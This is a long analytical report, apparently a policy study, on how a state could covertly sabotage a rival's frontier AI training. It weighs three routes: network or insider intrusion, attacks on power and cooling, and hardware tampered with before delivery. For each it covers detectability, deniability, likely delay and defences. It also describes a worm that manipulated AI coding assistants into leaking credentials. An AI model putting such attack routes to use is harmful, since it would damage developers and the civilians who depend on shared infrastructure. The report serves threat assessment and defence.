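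A test of the model alone will usually miss silent bugs. *torchtest2* (2026), which evaluates a checking tool, examined 27 documented silent bugs from two collections. The tool could not detect 21 of them because they were in the surrounding software, such as the training loop, the data loading or the communication between machines. The sample is small, and the bugs came from many projects of varying quality, but a frontier developer has far more of this surrounding software than most developers.

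Hendrycks and colleagues have a point, because competent engineers who can overlook faults that nobody was trying to hide could also overlook a planted one. But the Hugging Face case also supports Banerjee and Aarne, since disappointing performance showed that something was wrong before anyone knew the cause. How much sabotage could go undetected depends mainly on how accurately the developer can predict how well its model should perform.

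Developers work hard on such predictions. Before Reflection AI accepts a change to its core routines or moves to a new cluster, it trains a series of models of increasing size and checks that the loss is not materially affected. Before launch, it runs the final software at reduced scale and compares the loss, speed and memory use with its estimates. Comparing a run with a developer's own earlier runs can miss a fault that they share. Reflection AI also tests each optimised routine against a plain reference version, which can catch some of these faults. Wan and colleagues warn that some errors in new code appear only at full scale.

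No forecast for a new frontier model is exact, so the developer could mistake a small shortfall for bad luck, but a small shortfall would also gain the saboteur little time. If a planted fault wasted a tenth of the computation in a 90-day run and nobody ever found it, the finished model would be about as good as one that trained for 81 days, and the saboteur would have gained nine days. A fault that wasted half the computation would gain 45 days, but the model would fall far below its forecast, and engineers would probably investigate within the first weeks. The worst outcome for the developer would be a serious fault that it found only at the end and couldn't repair by further training, because it would then have to repeat the whole run.

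### Ways into the cluster

All this assumes that a state can get into a cluster whose weights it cannot steal. This is plausible because sabotage may require only a small change to the cluster, while theft requires sending out a lot of data. At two bytes per weight, Beam's weights alone take up about a terabyte. A developer that strictly limits outgoing traffic could block that transfer and still install an update containing a malicious change. The creators of fast16 likewise needed their malware to alter calculations, whether or not it could send data back to them.

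The first way in is over the network. Microsoft (2026) reports investigating intrusions into three kinds of software that businesses use to run AI: a gateway that connects users to models, a system that looks up documents for them, and a tool that automates workflows. Programs like these hold many passwords and access keys, so an intruder who takes over one can often get into other systems. None of the three was a training cluster, but a developer's training systems also depend on software that holds credentials and launches jobs.

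AI has made this kind of intrusion faster. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, summarises a threat report from the AI developer Anthropic on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, operators who included two Chinese undergraduates had AI search for software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. A state's hackers could already do such things, so they gain mostly speed and scale. Defenders have less time to react, and three hours is less than the average time between crashes on Reflection AI's cluster.

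A state could also recruit an insider. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that well-placed or extorted employees could tamper with weights or data. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. They worry about executives, who can often override security rules, and about junior engineers, who work directly on the training code and attract less attention. An insider knows what normal results look like and which systems nobody monitors, but can be arrested and questioned. According to Banerjee and Aarne, American economic espionage law clearly covers sabotage for a foreign government. They are less sure how the law would treat an employee who misused legitimate access without a foreign sponsor.

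Compromised software suppliers are a third way in, one that became common in 2026. Training software depends on many free packages that volunteers and companies maintain. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon linked a surge in poisoned packages to a North Korean hacking group. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes malware that steals a maintainer's credentials, uses them to infect every package the maintainer controls, then repeats this on each new victim. This way, one stolen account can lead to hundreds of poisoned packages within hours.

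One of these worms targeted programmers who use AI coding assistants. Its makers called it SANDWORM_MODE, and the security firm Socket.dev first described it in February 2026. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) analyses the campaign, which involved 19 malicious packages. The worm collected credentials, including keys for nine AI providers' services, and tampered with AI coding assistants to make them hand over more. On developers' own machines, it waited days before doing most of this, which made the damage harder to trace to the installation. If it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it erased the user's files.

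CrowdStrike had trouble detecting the worm even after studying it. Of the 14 behaviours its researchers examined, only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers. The rest looked like the normal activity of coding assistants and automated build systems, which also run commands, change settings and publish software.

SANDWORM_MODE was built to steal, and neither CrowdStrike nor WIRED reports that it reached a company that develops AI models, let alone a training run. A state that wanted to degrade a model would need to know far more about its target than the worm's makers did. The case is therefore evidence only about the first step, gaining access. Engineers at frontier AI companies also use coding assistants, and much of what the worm did was indistinguishable from those tools' ordinary work.

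### Defences

Developers can protect a saved model by computing a digital signature when they save each checkpoint. The signature is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this mainly against an intruder who swaps a developer's weights for others. The signature shows only that nobody has changed the checkpoint since it was saved, so it offers no protection from a fault in the training code.

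Isolating the training network makes it harder for an intruder to get in or to control malware already inside. Pretraining is fairly easy to isolate because it mostly reads prepared data from storage. Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. Reflection AI's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, more than pretraining did. The model practised its tasks in temporary environments across more than 20 clusters, two cloud providers and four regions, and some tasks required it to install software or contact other services. Reflection AI routes that traffic through filters and internal copies of software libraries, which reduces the exposure but does not eliminate it.

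Two-person review, which requires a colleague to approve every change to the training code, is the most direct defence against both insiders and poisoned updates, provided that the reviewer understands the change. Subtle flaws can get past experienced engineers, as the Hugging Face bug did. The number of changes also makes review difficult. Over three months, ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times, mostly to modify code or test new settings. Reflection AI freezes its code in a release version before a run and rejects any update to outside software that changes the results of a fixed set of tests, but it still had to add repairs while Beam was training.

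A record of failures during training would help investigators. At Reflection AI, two people are on call throughout a run, and they log each failure and restart with the time and the remedy. If a developer later suspected an intruder, it could search such a log for crashes that clustered around one machine, one update or one employee's shifts. The search would work only if the intruder could not edit the log, which is why Banerjee and Aarne ask for tamper-proof records. They consider the security of AI infrastructure seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market pressure alone will fix it.

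### How intrusion does on the three tests

The more damage an intruder does, the more likely the developer is to detect the sabotage. A developer would learn within minutes that its run had stopped, but would probably mistake a few deliberate crashes for ordinary ones. Hundreds of extra crashes or a set of deleted checkpoints would prompt an investigation. A fault planted in the training code could go unnoticed for days or weeks, and the first sign would most likely be a model that performed worse than forecast.

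A state can plausibly deny an intrusion, at least at first. CrowdStrike had not attributed SANDWORM_MODE to anyone five months after its discovery became public, and Anthropic's threat report says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. But the same report tied one espionage campaign to Russia's interests by its targets and habits, so AI has not made attribution hopeless. A state that relies on a recruited employee takes a greater risk, because that person can confess.

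Intrusion's greatest weakness is its limited effectiveness. Crashes alone delay the developer by hours or days. A hidden fault might delay it by a few weeks or, at worst, force it to repeat a run of about three months. To catch up, a state six months behind would have to force two such repeats, the second against a developer that knew what to look for.

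## Disruption of power and cooling

An attack on a site's electricity or cooling does not alter the model. The developer still has its checkpoints but may temporarily have nowhere to run them. The length of the outage depends mostly on whether the attacker only interrupts the supply or also breaks equipment. Electricity can return within hours, but a new large transformer can take more than two years to arrive.

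### What a training site needs

A training run draws a lot of electricity for months. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) calculate that a site with 100,000 GPUs needs about 131 megawatts of power capacity, including cooling. Machines in a large run draw an average of 70 to 80% of their rated maximum power. Demand is nearly constant from hour to hour, but it can jump within milliseconds because the accelerators work in step. These jumps strain the local grid and can disturb other users, such as hospitals.

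Almost all the electricity that a training cluster uses turns into heat. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. If the liquid stops circulating, the accelerators have to slow down or switch off within minutes to avoid damage. A cooling failure can therefore stop training even when the power supply is intact.

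Most data centres have batteries and backup generators, as the Modern War Institute at West Point notes. The batteries take over immediately and last for minutes, long enough to start the generators, which can run for as long as the operator can get fuel. Batteries and generators protect against a failure of the outside grid, but not against a fault in the site's own cooling or wiring. Operators who want full protection have to duplicate everything, including the accelerators. A bank might pay for that, but a developer that can restart from a checkpoint has less reason to.

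Some developers build their own power plants, mainly because a grid connection can take more than five years in some regions. A site with its own plant can keep training through a regional blackout. But if the plant breaks, the site may have no grid connection to fall back on. Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years for new gas turbines. A plant of solar panels and batteries is harder to disable all at once because it consists of many small, interchangeable units.

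### Why broken equipment matters more than an outage

A blackout, much like a crash, loses the developer some hours of computing. Broken equipment is worse because manufacturers of replacements have long queues. Transformers, which convert electricity to a voltage the site can use, are usually custom-built. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that the wait for one has grown over four years from about six months to more than two years.

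Other published figures vary with equipment size and supplier. The ones below come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025), a survey of the American market; the construction consultancy Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026); and an interview with the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026).

| Equipment | Delivery time | Source |
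|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, average | 29 months | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Large transformers, longest waits at Hitachi Energy | 40 months | S&P Global, January 2026 |
| Large generators | 23 to 24 months | Linesight, 2026 |
| Switchgear and battery backup | mostly 7 to 9 months | Linesight, 2026 |
| Cooling equipment | 6 to 9 months | Linesight, 2026 |

These waiting times are for ordinary new orders, and a frontier developer that lost a transformer would not have to wait its turn. It could take a unit from another site under construction, repair the damaged one or pay another buyer for an earlier place in the queue. Yury Dvorkin of Johns Hopkins University, whose study of the shortage Tuddenham describes, expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the most. Repair can also help a lot. Russian attacks have reportedly destroyed 7,000 transformers in Ukraine, and Hitachi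 Energy's chief executive says the Ukrainians have become good at repairing and building their own.

Several problems would slow recovery. A custom-built transformer from one site may not fit another, which is why the Johns Hopkins researchers recommend more standardised designs. The country that makes the part might also withhold deliveries. The developer's other sites are probably busy, and *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank American Security Project, estimates that 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. A developer that needed spare accelerators would therefore probably have to take them from its own research or its customers.

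How long a disruption delays a model's release depends on how much of the site is lost and whether the run can move elsewhere. Suppose the disruption starts 30 days into a 90-day run, the developer keeps a recent checkpoint at another location, and training speed is proportional to the number of working accelerators.

| What happens | Days to finish the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | None |
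| Power fails for six hours, and restarting takes six more | 60.5 | Half a day |
| The site loses a quarter of its capacity for six months | 80 | 20 days |
| The site is lost, and the run resumes two weeks later on half as many accelerators | 134 | 74 days |
| The site is lost for six months, and the developer has no substitute | 243 | About six months |

Only the last case would erase a six-month lead, and only if one of the world's richest companies could not find other computers. Pretraining is hard to move because it needs a very large group of closely linked accelerators. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites, and Reflection AI has done so.

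### The $20,000 estimate

The most quoted claim about sabotage of this kind is that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. It comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. Harris and Harris reached this conclusion after touring a working AI data centre with former special forces operators in November 2024.

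Gladstone has redacted the method, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The cost is one special forces operator's estimate, and elsewhere the report puts it as high as $30,000. The downtime is a spoken guess by the data centre's head of security, who answered, "A year? Six months at least." Given the delivery times above, that guess is believable for a site that lost something essential and had no spare. The cost is harder to judge. The report calls the attack "a strike", so it may well be physical, in which case the estimate is weak evidence of what a state could do covertly through a computer network.

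Harris and Harris also say the weakness is easy to fix, and that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. This has received less attention than their estimate of the attack's cost. If they are right, the estimate reflects a gap in one site's protection in 2024 more than a permanent feature of data centres.

The brothers also told TIME that they had learned of a real attack on one component of a similar data centre, which would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). They did not name the company or the attacker. The account is weak evidence because it has no date or second source, though companies have good reasons to keep such incidents quiet.

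### What hackers have done to power grids

The two best-documented cyberattacks on electricity supply caused short outages in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies cut off about 225,000 customers for one to six hours. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand, but the companies' control systems took months to recover fully. On 17 December 2016, a second attack cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity consumption for a little over an hour. A training site with working generators could have kept running through either outage.

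The industrial security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers in Kyiv had meant to cause lasting damage to equipment but failed. Stuxnet proved that software can break machines, but its targets were unusually fragile. Nobody has publicly documented a cyberattack that destroyed a large grid transformer or a data centre's cooling plant. Russia achieved outages of a few hours against a country it was already fighting, so an attack on a rival's AI developer is more likely to cause an outage than months of downtime.

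A Chinese hacking group that American officials call Volt Typhoon has gained lasting access to American infrastructure without switching anything off. According to American Security Project, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in February 2024 that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them during a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 compromised organisations. The hackers spent ten months inside one of them, a small-town Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and drinking water.

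Volt Typhoon is strong evidence that a state can break into American utilities' networks and stay there. It is much weaker evidence of what a state could do with that access, since the group is not known to have caused a blackout. According to CISA, China is keeping the access for a major crisis or conflict with the United States, and it could use it only once before American utilities started searching their networks for it. Delaying one company's training run by a day would not be worth that risk. A government that believed the run would decide the balance of power might judge differently, but it would then want damage that lasted longer than a day.

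Attackers could also disrupt cooling through the local water supply, which some cooling plants depend on. In November 2023, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard broke into a control device at a Pennsylvania water authority, forcing the authority to operate the system manually. The American Security Project points out that many of the utilities that serve data centres are small and have few IT staff, and that researchers have hardly studied data centres' dependence on them.

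### How long accidents last

Three accidents in 2025 suggest how long recovery takes when no attacker is interfering. In March, part of Google's cloud service in Ohio was down for about six hours after the site lost grid power and its backup batteries failed. In April, a grid collapse blacked out Spain and Portugal, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. In November, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest financial exchanges, for about ten hours.

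An accident in South Korea took far longer to recover from because it destroyed equipment. In September 2025 a battery caught fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, and firefighters needed about 22 hours to put it out. The fire took hundreds of public services offline, and about half were still down three weeks later. The government also permanently lost some data that had no other copy.

Backup equipment can also turn a small fault into a larger problem for the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The data centres kept running, but the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to act quickly to control the voltage. American Security Project reports that data centres later disconnected unexpectedly from grids in the eastern United States and Texas too, and that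 this led to new rules for connecting and monitoring them.

This record gives a saboteur some cover. Batteries, pumps and power lines fail, and an engineer who finds a site overheating will first suspect a mechanical fault or a colleague's mistake. But the cases that could pass for common accidents lasted only hours. Insurers, equipment makers and probably the police would investigate a fire or breakdown that closed a site for months.

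### Electricity as a lever in an arms race

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) makes a more general case for treating data centres as targets. Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. Their diagram shows what a country needs to build AI (accelerators, electricity, water, data and skilled workers) and how a shortage of one holds back the others. A country with plenty of accelerators stops expanding its AI capacity when it runs out of electricity for them. In an arms race, each side tries to remove its own shortages and worsen its rival's.

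The diagram helps to explain why power looks like such a tempting target in 2026. Power is already the main limit on new American data centres, according to the American Security Project, so any loss is difficult to make up from elsewhere. Clancy and Naugle's model identifies electricity as worth attacking, but it contains no numbers, so a government could not use it to estimate whether disabling one site would delay its rival by a week or a year. Clancy and Naugle plan a simulation as later work.

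Clancy and Naugle also mention that a state could, without any hacking, use propaganda to strengthen local opposition to data centres and to the electricity and water projects that supply them. Much of this opposition is genuine. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes bipartisan bills for statewide bans on new construction, and county-level bans already in force. It would therefore be difficult for anyone, including the saboteur, to show that foreign propaganda had changed any particular decision. The campaign could also affect only sites that did not exist yet, not a training run already under way.

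### Harm to neighbours, and the risk of escalation

A power cut large enough to stop a big training site could also cut off homes and hospitals on the same part of the grid. Transformer damage would affect them for longer. The local utility and the AI company would both need a replacement, and Dvorkin expects the richer buyer to get one first. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes him as saying that even without sabotage, Americans will "pay more and get less" because of the transformer shortage.

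Sabotage is harder to hide when it harms civilians. A company's engineers may stop investigating a crashed training run once it is running again, but when a city loses power, the utility, regulators and intelligence agencies investigate, and voters expect an answer. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included the blackouts in Ukraine. The charges also covered the NotPetya malware, which cost three American victims nearly $1 billion, so the blackouts alone might not have led to an indictment.

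A shared grid does give a saboteur one advantage, because people might not guess that the AI site was the target. But the victim could interpret the blackout as preparation for war, as American officials interpret Volt Typhoon's intrusions, and that misunderstanding could be more dangerous than knowing the real target. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, also agreed at the United Nations that states should not knowingly damage infrastructure that serves the public. Hendrycks and colleagues rank such attacks as more escalatory than covert sabotage.

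Attacking a site's own power plant or cooling would spare most of the neighbours, but it would also make the purpose obvious, since few people other than the AI developer would be affected. The harm might still spread, because many sites also run services for banks, hospitals and government offices.

States willing to be blamed have simpler options than covert sabotage. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and Iran's state media gave a reason for the strikes. In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes Russians unable to send emails, make payments or find their way around.

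These strikes did lasting damage of a kind that no known cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling has done. In September Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the Gulf sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups. Yandex lost supercomputers built on American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Iran and Ukraine were each already at war and had no need to hide their role. A state that wants to avoid a war has to give up most of this destructive power, and it would still risk the same retaliation if its victim traced a cyberattack to it.

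### What defenders can do

The most useful protection against lasting damage is a spare part, or an agreement to share one with other operators, which is easier when designs are standard. Cooling and power controls that staff can run by hand shorten an outage, as they did in Ukraine, and a checkpoint stored at a second site lets the developer move its run. These measures work even if no one knows who attacked or whether there was an attack, so they also help against fires and storms.

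Governments could also make it clearer who is responsible for protecting data centres. American Security Project criticises the United States for not classing them as a separate sector of critical infrastructure, which leaves no single agency to analyse the threats to them or lead the response. Different regulators oversee the data centres and the utilities that supply them. Harris and Harris accept that no site can be made impregnable, and aim instead to make any successful attack traceable enough for the victim to threaten retaliation.

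### Detectability, deniability and effectiveness

A developer notices a loss of power or cooling immediately but may need days or weeks to learn whether it was deliberate. If sabotage causes only a single cooling failure of a few hours, the developer might never learn that it wasn't an accident. Lasting damage or a second failure at the same company is much more likely to prompt a proper investigation.

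A state would struggle to plausibly deny an attack on the public grid, because the attack would harm many people and give many agencies a reason to find the culprit. A fault confined to one site would be easier to deny. Even a state that avoided formal blame might still be suspected, since only a few countries have both the skill to carry out such an attack and a reason to slow the developer down.

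An outage delays the developer by hours or perhaps a day, which is too short to help a state that is six months behind. Destroying power or cooling equipment could delay the developer by weeks or months, and by more than six months if it had neither spares nor another site. Nobody is publicly known to have done this covertly to a data centre.

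## Tampering with accelerators and other equipment before delivery

A state that tampers with equipment before delivery does so months or years before the training run starts, and never has to enter the cluster. Unlike an attack on power or cooling, which leaves the model intact, a flaw inside an accelerator can put errors into the weights. Data-centre operators have studied accidental flaws of this kind since at least 2018. Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate flaw in an AI accelerator, so measurements of accidental ones are the best available guide to what sabotage could do.

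### From design to delivery

An accelerator passes through many hands before it does any training.

| Stage | Who has access | What a state could in principle alter | How far the change would spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company and its suppliers of design software and ready-made circuits | The circuit itself | Every chip of that model |
| Fabrication | The foundry that prints circuits on silicon | The printed circuit or the quality of the process | All chips or some batches |
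| Packaging | Companies that join the processor to its memory | Connections and materials | Some batches |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers and parts suppliers | Components on the board | Some batches or one customer's order |
| Firmware | The chip company and server makers | The built-in software that starts and manages the machine | Every machine that installs it |
| Shipping | Freight companies, warehouses and customs | Whatever someone can change in an opened box | One shipment |

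Engineers call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. *TPAD* (2015), a proposal for preventing and detecting them, warns that compromised design software could insert one before the design reaches the foundry. It recommends processing the main circuit and the circuit that watches for Trojans separately, so that no design program has the complete plan. In tests, this did not make the chips slower.

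A change made early in the supply chain reaches the most machines, but it goes to everyone who buys that chip, possibly including the saboteur's own companies, and each additional customer raises the chance of discovery. Tampering with a shipment can single out one developer, but agents have to open the boxes one by one, and a frontier developer buys accelerators by the tens of thousands. Altered firmware could reach all of a developer's machines at once. However, the developer can replace it with a clean version, which isn't possible with a flawed circuit.

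### How a chip goes wrong without an error

Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator stores each number as a row of ones and zeros, and a worn or badly made circuit will occasionally turn a one into a zero or the reverse. Memory carries extra check digits that usually expose such errors. The circuits that do the arithmetic mostly have no such protection, so a wrong result enters the next calculation undetected, which is called silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a modern GPU for more than three million hours of computing time and found that only about 1% of the corrupted values were obviously invalid.

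The faults are also erratic. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU at ByteDance that was already known to be faulty. The same small training job ran on it 50 times and went wrong once. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance's engineers restarted a production run ten times from one checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of those attempts, at different points, which a mistake in the code would be unlikely to cause.

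Silent data corruption is rare in any one chip but common in a large cluster. By 2021 Facebook, now Meta, had found hundreds of CPUs that silently corrupted data, according to *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). Meta (2025) now puts the rate at about one device in a thousand and attributes it to increasingly dense circuits in accelerators. Google estimated that such corruption affected the training of its Gemini model every week or two. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent data corruption.

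In the most detailed published count, Lei and colleagues at ByteDance monitored training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 corruption incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The Llama 3 rate is one per 3.5 million, but it includes only corruption that stopped the job. At ByteDance's rate, a 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators would have about 111 incidents, caused by roughly 80 faulty chips. Meta's estimate would give 100 faulty chips, which is fairly close.

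### What faulty chips do to a model

Most faulty chips do little harm. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) borrowed 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they gave wrong results. They trained identical models on each of these machines and on a healthy one. During pretraining, the loss was nearly the same on all of them, although the weights drifted apart. When they trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The answers differed no more than they would have if the training examples had been reordered.

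One machine was an exception. Its loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. On other machines the loss jumped earlier, and the models had time to recover.

In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) used 12 faulty machines to study what separates harmless corruption from ruinous corruption. With cautious training settings, the worst final loss was about 0.3% above that of a healthy machine. With settings that made training less stable even on good hardware, several machines produced clearly worse results and one run collapsed. Another machine trained two models without trouble but ruined a third with wider layers. A fault can therefore be harmless until a developer trains a particular kind of model.

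In the largest experiment, *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) trained small models 7,664 times on 16 GPUs, with a simulated permanent defect in one GPU. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs finished with no measurable harm. For the smaller of their two models, 17% to 42% of runs crashed, and 0.5% to 11% finished with a worse model. The less precise formats, which developers increasingly use to save time, made crashes more common and silent damage rarer. Simulated defects that occurred only occasionally had no measurable effect on the final loss.

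These averages hide some damage that engineers watching only the loss would miss. Tyagi and colleagues found lower scores on reading and reasoning tests even in some models whose loss looked normal. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two very small models, the faults behind the largest jumps in loss tended to fade, while some that barely moved the loss left the most lasting change. In production, only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents showed up as a visible failure. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), however, traces sudden loss spikes in a real run to a single faulty GPU.

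All these experiments are far smaller than a frontier run, so they could overstate or understate the harm faulty hardware would do to one. Ma and colleagues ran each model entirely on a faulty machine, whereas one bad accelerator among 100,000 contributes very little to each update. But a frontier run also lasts much longer, so errors have more time to build up.

### What this implies about deliberate faults

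Natural faults would help hide a few planted ones. A developer that expects 80 faulty accelerators will not be alarmed by 90, and its engineers usually suspect their own code first. Zheng and colleagues write that engineers often lose days or weeks this way before suspecting the hardware. Standard indicators such as temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts were normal on the defective GPUs they examined.

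Ten extra faulty accelerators would achieve almost nothing. Training averages the work of many accelerators, which dilutes one chip's errors, and in the experiments most faults left the model unharmed. To do reliable damage, a saboteur would need faults that were severe or very numerous. Severe faults crash the run or make the loss jump. Many identical faults in chips from one batch would not look like natural wear, which affects chips one at a time and at different ages. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared before the machines went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year.

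Engineers look for bad chips by giving two of them the same calculation and comparing the answers. If every chip has the same flaw, both may give the same wrong answer, and the comparison would miss it. Fast16 exploited the same weakness by infecting a whole network. A flaw in every chip would still have to go unnoticed in testing by the chip company and all its other customers.

A saboteur at the design stage would also have to choose a flaw years before the victim wrote its training software, and couldn't test it on the victim's model because that model would not exist yet. Whether a natural fault causes an error depends on the exact calculation and the numbers in it, so a planted flaw might do nothing, or it might crash every chip in the first week.

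The delay from scattered faults is easy to estimate. ByteDance's newest system lets training resume within about an hour once it has isolated the suspect machines. If each incident delayed training by one hour in total, the 111 natural incidents in the example above would take up 4.6 days of a 90-day run, and a saboteur who doubled the number of incidents would add another 4.6 days. A developer without such tools would lose more time. Zheng and colleagues calculate that the older method, repeating the job until the fault reappears, could use nearly three times the computation of the whole run to find the rarest faults. In practice, a developer would give up long before that and replace all the suspect machines.

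### Interference on record

The nearest precedent is Iran's enrichment programme. Its nuclear chief, Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, said in January 2007 that somebody had manipulated power supplies imported through Turkey, which then failed and destroyed 50 centrifuges at Natanz. He said Iran checked all imported equipment before using it after that. If he was right, the sabotage worked once, on a small scale, but made another attempt harder.

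In the best-documented case of a state tampering with computer equipment in transit, the US National Security Agency (NSA) did it to spy. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in May 2014 describe how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign customers, installed surveillance implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. Photographs show staff opening a package from the US manufacturer Cisco. In one operation, the implant made contact with the NSA several months after delivery. John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, complained to President Obama that the interceptions would destroy confidence in American technology.

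The documents are strong evidence that a state can tamper with selected shipments and remain undiscovered for months. They provide little evidence about accelerators, which arrive in far greater numbers and undergo much more demanding testing than routers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers with advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, to catch illegal resale to China. The trackers do not affect the servers' calculations, but hiding them required physical access to the equipment.

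The most famous accusation that China tampered with hardware before delivery remains unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had hidden tiny chips on server boards that subcontractors in China made for the American company Supermicro. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021. Nobody has produced one of the chips for public examination. This is a serious gap in the evidence because a physical implant can't erase itself as malware can.

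On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for China to comply with American export rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator said the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation and documents. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips and unnamed American experts who had supposedly called the technology mature. Neither point shows that the H20 contained such features.

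Nvidia denied it at once. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Sun, 2025). According to CPO Magazine, Reber cited as a warning the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government design for encrypted telephones with a built-in way for officials to listen in. A researcher soon found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the plan. Reber argued that a hidden switch for one government is a weakness that others can find and use.

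The dispute then turned to trade. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In December Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs, including their location, and again denied that its chips have a kill switch. By the end of 2025 the regulator had published no technical evidence of a backdoor. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to warn of a backdoor whether or not it believed there was one.

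Suspicion of tampering alone can therefore leave a country with less computing power. A government that persuades its own developers to refuse the best available chips slows them more surely than a few faulty chips would.

### Who could tamper with whose equipment

The United States and its partners control the stages of production where tampering would reach deepest into the hardware. American companies design most of the world's advanced accelerators, including Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the memory comes mainly from South Korea. China also makes accelerators, notably Huawei's, but Chinese AI developers have long preferred Nvidia's when they could get them.

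This gives the United States far better opportunities than China, though it has less need to use them because it can refuse to sell, and it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Tampering would be useful only with the chips that China still gets, such as weaker models it may legally buy or smuggled ones. Smuggled chips are the easier target because they pass through middlemen and the buyer cannot ask the manufacturer for help, a problem that Iran also had. But if one sabotaged American accelerator were discovered, every foreign customer would have a reason to buy elsewhere. Chambers made the same complaint about routers, and Nvidia's sales are many times larger than Cisco's were.

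China mostly has access to the equipment around the accelerator. Perrigo reports Gladstone AI's warning that many critical data-centre components, including generators and transformers, are made mostly or exclusively in China. Chinese factories also supply many circuit boards and the parts on them. A flaw in a power supply or transformer can stop a machine or a site, but it can't introduce subtle errors into a chip's calculations. Tampering before delivery would therefore mostly give China another way to cause the crashes and outages that developers already handle.

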